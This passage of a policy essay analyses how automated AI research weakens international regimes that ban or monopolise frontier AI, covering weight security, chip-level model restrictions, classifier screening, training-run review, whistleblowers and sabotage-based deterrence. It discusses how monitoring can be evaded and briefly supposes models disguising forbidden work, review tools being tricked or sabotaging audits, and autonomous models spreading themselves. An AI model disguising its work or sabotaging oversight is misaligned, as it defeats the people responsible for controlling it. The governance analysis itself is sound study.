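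Training a model also creates many copies of it. Developers run the model on large numbers of chips and regularly save its weights so they can resume after a failure. Tamper-proof logs of the whole process would help, but Barnett notes that people may be able to recover weights from the physical behaviour of the hardware. This would be much easier for a developer than for an outsider, because the developer has the hardware in its own building.

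An honest state therefore can't prove that it has deleted a model, and its rivals have a reason to keep copies of their own. Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for attempts to move the weights. But someone may have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

### Allowing chips to run only approved models

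A stolen model is useless without chips that will run it. A regime could let chips run only approved models, bar them from running listed dangerous ones, or limit the size of the models they run. Scher thinks the difficulty of testing models is a reason to prefer an approved list, since inspectors can't show that an unlisted model is incapable of research.

They would have the same difficulty with the models on the list. Developers can leave research skills out of the training data, train a model to lose them, or teach it to refuse forbidden requests. Scher says none of these methods is robust. Ansari adds that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls in the surrounding platform may survive. Chips would therefore have to treat an altered copy of an approved model as a different model.

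A chip also needs a trustworthy way to report which model it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that can confirm which software is running on it without revealing the code or weights. The H100 has one, but security researchers have found flaws in similar protections on small devices, and a protection that works in a well-guarded data centre may fail elsewhere. Under an international agreement, the state that owns the chips may itself try to cheat, and it can take them apart.

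Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure against a competent state that would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Fitting the stronger ones to existing chips could then take another year or two, if the regime already knew where the chips were. The closest precedent Scher and colleagues give is digital rights management, which media companies use to prevent unauthorised copying, and it has a poor record.

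In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider two further ways to check what chips are doing. Inspectors could intercept the data that chips exchange, or measure physical signs such as power use and compare them with the declared work. They expect that a determined state could get around both methods, as well as the protections built into chips, until research makes substantial progress. Their analysis covers operations that use thousands of chips for months, so solving these problems would still not cover the much smaller clusters that can run a stolen model.

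Until better hardware exists, most plans rely on inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for preventing monitored facilities from breaking an agreement. Seven use on-site inspectors, and only four use mechanisms built into chips. If no available method gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would be effective at known sites, but people would lose the benefits of AI systems that the regime was meant to let them keep using.

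### Screening what models do

A regime might prefer to allow capable models but monitor their work for forbidden research. Programs called classifiers would scan users' prompts, the models' answers and the models' use of other software, and flag anything that looked like forbidden research.

Cheaper hardware checks won't be enough to tell whether a model is doing AI research. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, while a model that is answering questions can run on a small group of chips that exchange little data with others. The MIRI draft therefore allows limits on the connections between chips, which would hinder training without preventing ordinary use. But a research-capable model does much of its research by answering questions and writing code. The chips may behave much the same whether the model is designing medical software or a better training method, so inspectors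 have to look at the content of the model's work.

AI companies already use classifiers to detect other kinds of misuse. Scher thinks they could easily screen for AI research too, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covered everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that an auditor can check for undeclared work. This could help to show that everything had been screened, though someone would still have to decide which work was forbidden.

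That decision is hard because legal and illegal research can look alike. An agent training a small network to read X-rays, which the draft would permit, may write much the same code as one testing a new method for language models. Users, or the models themselves, may also disguise forbidden work as something permitted.

Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms. Suppose companies handle a billion sessions a day and one in a million involves forbidden research. A classifier that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 990 real cases a day and about a million false ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, so the regime would need further automated checks before anyone investigated.

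A long project gives the classifier many chances to detect it. If each session had a 1 percent chance of detection and the chances were independent, a project that used 1,000 sessions would almost certainly trigger at least one alarm. They probably aren't independent, because a disguise that works once is likely to work again. Screening should therefore be good at catching careless users but less dependable against a well-prepared project.

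Ansari's ratings suggest a similar difference between ordinary users and states. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. But Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and rated the other two slightly more strictly. If the ratings are right, a government could use many of these tools to supervise companies at home well before rival governments could rely on them to supervise each other.

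Scher thinks inspectors could be highly confident in the results of screening only if they had also found and monitored virtually every cluster that can run a capable model, since such a model needs so few chips.

### Reviewing training runs for new methods

The remaining control is to look for the results of secret research. A covert project might develop a better method on its own small cluster and then need a large cluster to train a model with it. Under the MIRI draft, large clusters are monitored, and anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP has to show inspectors all the code and data. The run may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying behaviour.

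A new method in the code would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban. Scher considers this review especially valuable because it could keep a covert project from using the world's largest clusters to scale up its discoveries. The review also takes advantage of the difference in hardware, since it applies at the stage where a project needs the most chips.

AI tools could do much of the checking without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. For example, a tool might report that a program contains a new training method without revealing the program. Software companies already use AI to look for bugs and security problems, and some of these tools could be adapted to look for forbidden methods. But inspectors would need to know that the tool had examined every run, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the review.

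New data is harder to recognise than new code. A developer could keep an approved method and still get a better model by training it on examples written by a stronger AI system. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data or the models that may produce it, and using software to detect AI-written text. It would be difficult to define which improvements are forbidden. Scher also proposes testing finished models for unexplained gains in ability, but developers can't predict ability from the inputs well enough for such a gain to prove a violation.

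A project that both develops and trains its models on hidden chips would avoid this review, but the review would still limit the project's training runs to the size its hidden cluster allowed.

### Open models and chip rules in late 2026

Securing a model's weights helps only if the owner wants to keep them private. In 2026, several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these models were not far behind the best closed ones.

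From January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's composite index. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can't easily tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to how far open models trail at research.

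These estimates suggest that if closed models become capable of automating research, models with similar abilities could be available to download within four to ten months, unless their developers withhold them. Nobody can recall the weights after thousands of people have saved them. The MIRI draft concedes that a regime couldn't stop people from using models already released, and proposes only to prevent large modifications to them.

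Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Companies can close suspicious accounts or limit how much each customer uses, but they can't hide the answers, because customers pay for them. Distillation doesn't produce an exact copy, and it still requires a training run, which a regime could inspect if the run took place on monitored chips.

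American policy in November 2026 focused on access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, which let them use hardware they couldn't import. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

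The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 760 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, in about 15 days. They could also hold 58 copies of a one-terabyte model.

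The high threshold suits the rule's purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US Commerce Department says it wants to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. The rule may well do that, but the threshold is far too high to prevent a small group from running a capable model.

The rule also depends mainly on who the customer is. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use, but otherwise doesn't distinguish between uses of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that governments could introduce in about a year to establish where chips are, who is using them and for what purpose. They suggest the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

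The United States dropped its export control on weights in the same rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in January. The government never enforced that framework, so repealing it changed little in practice. But the repeal left the country without an export category specifically for model weights while the government was tightening access to the chips that run them.

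### Are models easier to watch than people?

Scher argues for monitoring AI systems mainly because it raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. A regime can record everything a model reads and writes, search the records, and test copies of the model as often as it likes. Doing the same to a person would violate rights that many countries protect. A ban on some uses of a model also leaves people free to think about and discuss the subject.

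But the records of a model's work include what its users wrote. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Controls on researchers would intrude deeply on the lives of several thousand people, perhaps tens of thousands. Screening all inference would intrude less on each person but would process the words of everyone who uses AI. Automated systems that reported only suspected violations would reduce the intrusion, if users could trust whoever ran them.

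Governments would also have to write much of the law from scratch. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and an American order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari finds that neither threshold applies to the computation used to run a finished model.

The practical case for model controls is stronger. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and the largest are hard to hide. A regime that monitored those sites well could deny a covert project nearly all of that power. If 16 H100s can run at most 80 automated researchers, as the slow-corporations essay's guess implies, a cluster of 100,000 could run up to 500,000. Limiting a covert project to 80 automated researchers instead of 500,000 would be a major achievement, even if inspectors never found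 the project.

The project would still exist, though, and might have years to work. With downloaded or stolen weights and a small hidden cluster, it could avoid screening, approved-model rules and reviews of training runs, because these apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Rules against training new models wouldn't affect a model it already had, and better security wouldn't recover the weights. To find the cluster, a regime would need purchase records, intelligence work or someone willing to report it. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, and the three that depend on people (whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work) are the ones states could start using soonest.

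## What can controls on people still do?

However much of the research AI systems do, a person still has to start a covert project, obtain a capable model and chips, find a building with enough electricity, and keep everyone involved quiet. The argument that automation makes controls on researchers obsolete applies mainly to one function of those controls, denying a project the experts it needs. Controls on people can also keep models and chips from leaking, bring in reports of violations, deter people from starting, and catch research that uses too little hardware for chip controls to detect. Most of these functions would still matter if AI did all the research.

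### Fewer experts to watch

While some tasks still need people, automation makes those people more valuable. A researcher who used to direct five colleagues can now direct dozens of agents, so a project loses more if it can't recruit that person. In a post on covert projects, MIRI guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. If algorithmic progress currently cuts the compute needed by 3× a year, a fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would then take 12.6 years instead of 4.2. Controls on these researchers, a tenth of the technical staff at top companies, would therefore add about eight years. MIRI calls its figures "uncertain gut estimates", and they apply to a world in which people do most of the research.

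Agents could undermine this by doing what the 500 do or by making everyone else better at it. The group to watch stays small if directing agents takes rare research taste. But if an ordinary programmer can direct a research-capable model well enough, the pool of possible leaders grows from hundreds towards the millions who have basic AI skills. TasteVal compared models with experts, but a better test of this point would give the same agents to experts and ordinary programmers and compare how far each group got.

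Inspectors would also have to identify the critical people. Contributor lists show who worked on a model but not whose decisions made it good, and the people best at directing agents may not be the ones who wrote the important papers five years ago.

### People who can reach weights and chips

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that people are always the most likely source of leaks in a secure project. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and Soviet spies still got in even though the FBI checked everyone's background. An automated laboratory would have far fewer people to vet, but each might have access to something more valuable.

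The methods for monitoring AI researchers are mostly familiar. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices, secure rooms that ban personal phones and laptops, and the checks of network activity and badge records that companies use to catch people secretly working a second job. Governments already use similar measures for classified work, though oversight by outside inspectors would be new. Investigators could also pose as a covert project to catch chip owners willing to rent or sell to one.

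A regime would apply these controls to a job, regardless of how much the person doing it knows about AI. A system administrator who can copy the weights matters more here than a famous researcher who can't, even though the administrator probably wouldn't be on a list of AI researchers.

Controls on insiders stop only leaks through insiders. They don't prevent a hacker from stealing a model file from outside or a developer from releasing it on purpose. They also do nothing about a copy that has already been leaked or released, or about a government that uses its own model in secret. They are most useful when a model's owner has always kept it private and wants to continue.

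### Who would report a secret project?

Satellites and power records can reveal large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

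MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its draft. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about a different proposal, includes an estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before a deal. That is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips at today's stock. Even 10,000 H100s could run up to 50,000 automated researchers if each needs a fifth of a chip, so a regime has good reason to want people who will report hidden chips.

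Protecting whistleblowers has wider support than tracking researchers. Five of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include whistleblower protections, and four include human intelligence and interviews. Only two would monitor researchers' employment, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Whistleblowers can also report any kind of violation, so Baker and colleagues count a whistleblower programme as a complete layer of verification.

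#### Whistleblowers

Scher uses as a model the whistleblower programme that the US Securities and Exchange Commission runs under the Dodd-Frank Act. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects, lets them stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Copying the payment rule would be awkward, because a regulator may have nothing to collect from a secret project. A control regime would have to fund the rewards itself, and might have to offer informants more than a state was paying them to stay silent.

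Money won't help someone whose own government is running the project. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects an informant from retaliation at home. Their draft agreement would void any secrecy contract that prevents a report, treat retaliation as a violation, and offer asylum and safe travel to informants and their families. The United States has made similar offers. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

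A credible report can lead to an inspection within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The United States and China are the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Refusing would at least alert the other country. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such an inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

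Domestic law also has gaps. The European Union protects people who report violations of its AI Act. In the United States, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far existing law would protect staff who raised concerns inside a government-led project. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress legislate on whistleblower protections in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

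#### Interviews and attestations

Inspectors could also question researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows with staff at chemical plants. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but it could put an official from the violating government in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, which seems much more likely to produce honest answers. Scher also lists lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, though scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

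A company known to the regime would regularly submit attestations, which are statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that it is doing no forbidden research and has none planned. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's accounts every quarter and sets criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers attestations cheap but useless against a highly competent violator.

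Automation adds another weakness, because employees can only vouch for work they know about. If agents do the research, five honest people could sign a false statement. The signatories would need access to the agents' logs, and someone would have to check that the logs were complete.

#### What if nobody on the team talks?

A small team has fewer potential informants, but a long project gives each of them more time to change their mind. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of how secrets fail and fitted it to known scandals. In the version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, each of *N* people has a chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If the team stays the same size, the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

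1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

For ten people who each have a 1 percent chance a year, this gives 9 percent in the first year, 62 percent after ten years and 94 percent after thirty. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent a year, the result is still 26 percent after thirty years. These values of *p* are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the members are independent, which would not be true of a carefully chosen team.

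The project only has to stay secret until it succeeds. Chip controls help even if they only slow the research, because they leave more time for someone to expose it.

AI also makes it easier for a project's leaders to rely only on people they trust completely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that even dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, whereas developers could make an AI workforce loyal to a single person. These agents would replace the staff who might have refused orders or informed on the leaders.

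Even so, the leaders would need people outside the team to sell them chips, install the cooling and supply the power. These people would know that the cluster exists, though they may not know what it is for. The MIRI draft protects suppliers and contractors as well as employees, and a regime could make sure that chip resellers and data-centre technicians know how to report something odd.

Informants in small groups face a greater personal risk. If only three people knew about a hidden cluster, the project's leaders can infer from an inspection that one of the three probably talked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies how to choose inspection targets so that any single report stays deniable. Presumably this means inspecting some sites that nobody reported, which would use up scarce inspections, since the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per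 country a year.

Intelligence agencies would still recruit human sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make these sources more important because it will flood other channels with noise and disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion. The article also concedes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers will operate, so human sources may become both more valuable and harder to run.

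### What does the law deter?

Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but he has no data on how AI researchers would respond.

Progress may also fall by less than effort does. If the two fell in proportion, the 4.2 years between the draft's thresholds would become 42 years at 10 percent of the effort and about 420 at 1 percent. But if progress follows the square root of effort, because many researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results, those figures become 13 and 42 years. Even 13 years is long enough to make the law worthwhile.

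Automation could greatly shorten the delays that controls on people cause. Suppose a law deters 99 percent of the 5,000 technical staff at top companies from AI research. The other 50 are scattered across several countries and afraid to contact one another, so they could hardly build a frontier model together. Now suppose each of them has a research-capable model and 16 H100s. Going by the slow-corporations essay's guess, each could run about 40 automated researchers on half the chips and use the rest for experiments. Together, they would have 2,000 automated researchers and about $25 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. They would still be short of computing power for experiments and would often repeat one another's work, but the law would no longer remove 99 percent of the research effort.

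There is some historical evidence for both sides. *Restricting Dangerous Research* uses American controls on cryptography as an example of how hard it is to stop research from spreading. Export rules classed encryption software as a munition, which kept the law professor Peter Junger from discussing technical details with foreign students. In 2000 the government dropped most limits on retail and open-source encryption, and an appeals court ruled in Junger's favour. Scher and colleagues cite the same rules as a precedent that worked, because the rules held back private use of cryptography until 1996. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with DNA. If most AI researchers came to regard frontier work the same way, a ban would need less policing.

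A government that runs a secret project won't prosecute its own staff for working on it. Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare such work a serious offence even when done under orders, much as the CIA's director told all employees in 1973 to report activities outside the agency's charter. This might encourage an official to refuse or to inform, but a leader who intends to cheat can make the same declaration. The threat of action by other states, from sanctions to the destruction of its data centres, might deter a state, but those other states would first have to find out about the project.

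A commenter on MIRI's post asks what would stop a criminal organisation such as a drug cartel from building superintelligence, given its money and the number of researchers who might defect once their work became illegal. MIRI replies that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, that social pressure would hold most researchers back, and that few people have the know-how. A model that could do AI research would supply much of that know-how, so MIRI's answer would then depend almost entirely on keeping chips away from the cartel.

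### Ideas that need few chips

Chip controls are based on the assumption that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, but a new approach might not. MIRI's post on covert projects notes that about two-thirds of the recent innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less hardware than 16 H100s, so the draft's chip limits would block only about a third of such work. Those innovations improved existing methods, but Scher and colleagues also worry about different kinds of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain or older approaches that use hand-written rules. A few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to work on these. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

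Scher names "rogue academics" and researchers with few resources as one of three main threats. He expects them to make progress slowly, or through a new approach, "if at all". If they did succeed, chip controls might never have detected them, so controls on people seem like a natural backup.

Controls on people would be a poor way to catch research into alternatives to large neural networks. The list of 5,000 technical staff comes from companies that train such networks, and somebody working on an alternative might be a neuroscientist or a hobbyist. A regime could search published papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear research, and idealists who believe in their work may well publish it. To find the rest, the regime would have to monitor several other fields, where most work is harmless. Inspectors would also need to know what to look for, and MIRI says it doesn't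 yet have a good working definition of restricted research.

Models could also search for new approaches on the same small machines. Current agents seem bad at this, since hardly any of the solutions in the *Beyond Final Scores* study were really new. For now, a breakthrough of this kind probably depends on people. But each attempt takes little compute, so an agent that rarely has an original idea could still find a breakthrough if a project left it running for years.

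### Researchers who move abroad

Tracking works only where inspectors can go. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may keep inspectors out of classified research programmes, even those that follow the rules. In a post on countries outside an agreement, MIRI adds that even a few researchers moving could disproportionately help a foreign programme, because so few people can advance the frontier.

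The MIRI draft would prohibit people and companies from member countries from helping with banned research, wherever they are. Those who break the rule abroad would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, as the United States already does for some of its scientists. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away. These measures would be hard to apply to a researcher who is a citizen of a non-member country and goes home.

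Before automation, a country outside the agreement would need to recruit a large team, and a travel rule that stopped most of the recruits would defeat the project. If ten people and a research-capable model are enough, the rule has to stop nearly everyone. Those ten would still need hardware, however. MIRI relies mainly on export controls to keep advanced chips out of such countries, and expects their existing stock to shrink as chips fail or become obsolete. Once research is automated, an emigrant who carries a copy of the model's weights or can arrange a shipment of chips may be more dangerous than one with an outstanding publication record.

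### From what people know to what they can reach

AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, goes furthest in abandoning secrecy. It proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and "make all AI research public". *Additional research for Plan A* argues that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't, so the plan heavily limits algorithmic progress and lets computing power grow.

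Secrecy still protects methods that agents can't easily rediscover, so a regime can accept part of this reasoning without publishing everything. Containing human expertise also remains central if a halt begins before anyone has a research-capable model. Once such models exist, monitoring former researchers protects less each month, because more of what they know is also available from a machine. A regime would do better to ask who can copy weights, read research logs, operate a large cluster or sell chips, and who would notice misuse. Access and sales records can identify most of these people. Controls on that access would also intrude less on people who have left the field, since they end when the access does.

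How soon the emphasis should change depends on what AI can do. In the table below, an assistant helps with parts of a person's work. A research intern completes well-defined tasks under human direction. An automated researcher carries out whole projects that people choose and judge, and a fully autonomous system makes those choices as well. Entries marked "evidence" are supported by measurements or documented cases, while those marked "judgement" rest mainly on reasoning.

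| Function | Assistant | Research intern | Automated researcher under human direction | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching scarce experts | Strong: frontier models take large specialist teams (evidence) | Starts to weaken: agents do much of the coding, but people set the direction (evidence) | Depends on whether directing agents takes rare skill (judgement) | Almost none (judgement) |
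| Guarding access to weights, chips and records | Useful, though a stolen model can't replace a team (judgement) | More useful as models do more of the work (judgement) | Most useful while no copy has leaked (judgement) | Weakens sharply once a copy leaks, since the thief needs no experts (judgement) |
| Bringing in reports | Strong: many people know about a project (evidence from other industries) | Starts to weaken as teams shrink (judgement) | Weak inside the team; suppliers and technicians can still report (judgement) | Depends almost entirely on outsiders (judgement) |
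| Deterring through law | Strong against companies, weak against states (judgement) | Much the same (judgement) | Weakens: each person who ignores the law can run a team (judgement) | Weak: one willing person with chips may be enough (judgement) |
| Catching ideas that need few chips | Weak: the people may work outside AI (judgement) | Still weak, but agents rarely find new ideas (evidence) | Weaker if agents become more original (judgement) | Very weak: the search may need no researcher at all (judgement) |

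## What does automation mean for a regime that bans or monopolises frontier AI?

How much automated AI research weakens a regime depends on what the regime relies on besides controls on human researchers. The MIRI draft would halt frontier development everywhere. Other proposals would reserve it for one international project, or have rival states stop each other by threatening sabotage.

| Design | Controls it relies on | What automation removes | What still works |
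|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Training limits, monitored chips, a research ban | The small group of people able to break the ban, and the freedom to leave inference alone | Limits on large training runs |
| Single international project | A compute cap for everyone else, vetted staff, a secure site | The benefit of employing most of the world's experts | Chip controls and the project's lead |
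| Deterrence by sabotage | Espionage and the ability to disable data centres | Human signs of progress, and perhaps the time to respond | Threats against large, visible sites |

### A worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues designed their halt to begin before any AI system could automate AI research, so it leaves people free to use existing models.

Once models can do the banned research, any cluster that runs one could be used for it. The regime then has to monitor inference as well as training, or accept that its research ban applies only to people. The limits on training would still hold back large projects for some years.

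A halt also relies on other developers being slow to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. Both estimates assume that the follower must build its own models. A follower with a copy of the leader's research-capable model would start at the leader's level, so the halt would need almost every country to take part from the beginning.

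### One project for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility as the only place where advanced AI could legally be developed. Everyone else would face a cap on training compute, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, the figure the MIRI draft later used. Cloud companies would enforce the cap at first. Member states would then track AI chips and restrict exports of the equipment used to make them, and the consortium would lower the cap as methods improved.

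Scientists at the facility would undergo strict background checks, work in separate compartments and accept monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who broke a secrecy agreement could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would keep former staff out of similar projects. *Taking control* (2023), a follow-up proposal, would also have the consortium help prevent illegal development elsewhere.

The consortium's hiring would itself act as a control on researchers. It would offer them money and computing power that nobody else could match, and every expert on its staff would be unavailable to a secret rival. Automation removes most of this benefit, because a rival with a model that can do research needs fewer experts. Non-compete clauses lose value for the same reason. The consortium's plan to keep its hardware off the internet becomes more important, since one copy of the model file could replace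 many of the people those clauses bind.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that relies less on controlling staff. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found the project, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

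A ban or monopoly on frontier AI controls models and chips, so automation weakens it less than it weakens a non-compete clause. But a project that uses its model for research has to run it on many chips every day, so splitting the weights protects stored copies better than copies in use.

A narrower monopoly might be enough. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes reserving for an international project only the large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technology. Companies could train other large models under regular audits, perhaps with supervisors from the project on their staff. Close oversight is practical because few companies can afford training runs this large, and companies that can profit from permitted models have less reason to cheat.

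This version restricts the capability that causes the trouble, but it needs a test that can rule that capability out, and nobody has one yet. Forethought also acknowledges that outsiders might add forbidden abilities to a permitted model through further training. As of late 2026, the leading companies already sell models that can run many AI experiments, so the project would have to withdraw existing products as well as prevent new ones.

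### Rivals that sabotage each other

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime that could work without a treaty. Major powers would watch one another's AI projects and disable any that threatened to give one state overwhelming power. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as an activity that would clearly justify disruption.

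Automated research therefore sets off the sabotage, but it also makes the rival's progress harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and its developers attributed part of their success to better algorithms. A state may miss a breakthrough like that and let its rival become dominant, or mistakenly believe one has happened and start an unnecessary conflict.

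The original proposal also lists the professional activities of AI scientists among the signs to watch, but these reveal less when agents do most of the work. It is hard to tell even from inside a company whether people are still making the decisions, as METR's wide range of estimates for the speed-up at Anthropic suggests. A foreign intelligence agency would have to work this out without cooperation.

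The regime might also have little time to respond. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has wanted to find out. This argument works for a government deciding whether to take a risk, but it doesn't help an agency that can't tell what its rival is doing.

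*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence depends on how visible AI projects are, whether states can sabotage them and how long a breakout would take, and it treats all three as open questions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. Missiles are also useless against a small hidden cluster running a stolen model, because nobody knows where it is.

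### Starting before or after research-capable models exist

All three designs are easier to run if they start early. Before anyone has a model that can do AI research, a regime can concentrate on large training runs and a few thousand experts. Afterwards, it also has to police every cluster that could run such a model and account for every copy.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and classifies them by how easily governments could recover.

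| How reversible | What governments could lose or face |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse international inspection; deterrence and enforcement are too weak |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to spread training over many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes for the worse |
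| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; autonomous models spread by themselves |

Everything in the last row involves knowledge or software, which nobody can take back. Barnett's "catastrophically dangerous" category includes even a model that could do little damage itself, if it could automate enough AI research to lead to a directly harmful model.

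The losses also make one another worse. In Barnett's analysis, a failure of research restrictions can lead to better algorithms, and those can lead to a dangerous model, which worsens the original failure. Controls on researchers are most useful before this cycle starts, because tightening them won't undo a research-capable model once it exists.

The classification rests on judgement, and something classed as "reversible" may still be hard to reverse. A hostile state, for example, may refuse inspectors for decades. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, whereas no diplomatic agreement would recover a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

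Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether it could start a dangerous chain of research by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. But an opponent of a halt could use the same uncertainty to argue that governments would be giving up a great deal to avoid a threshold that may be far away.

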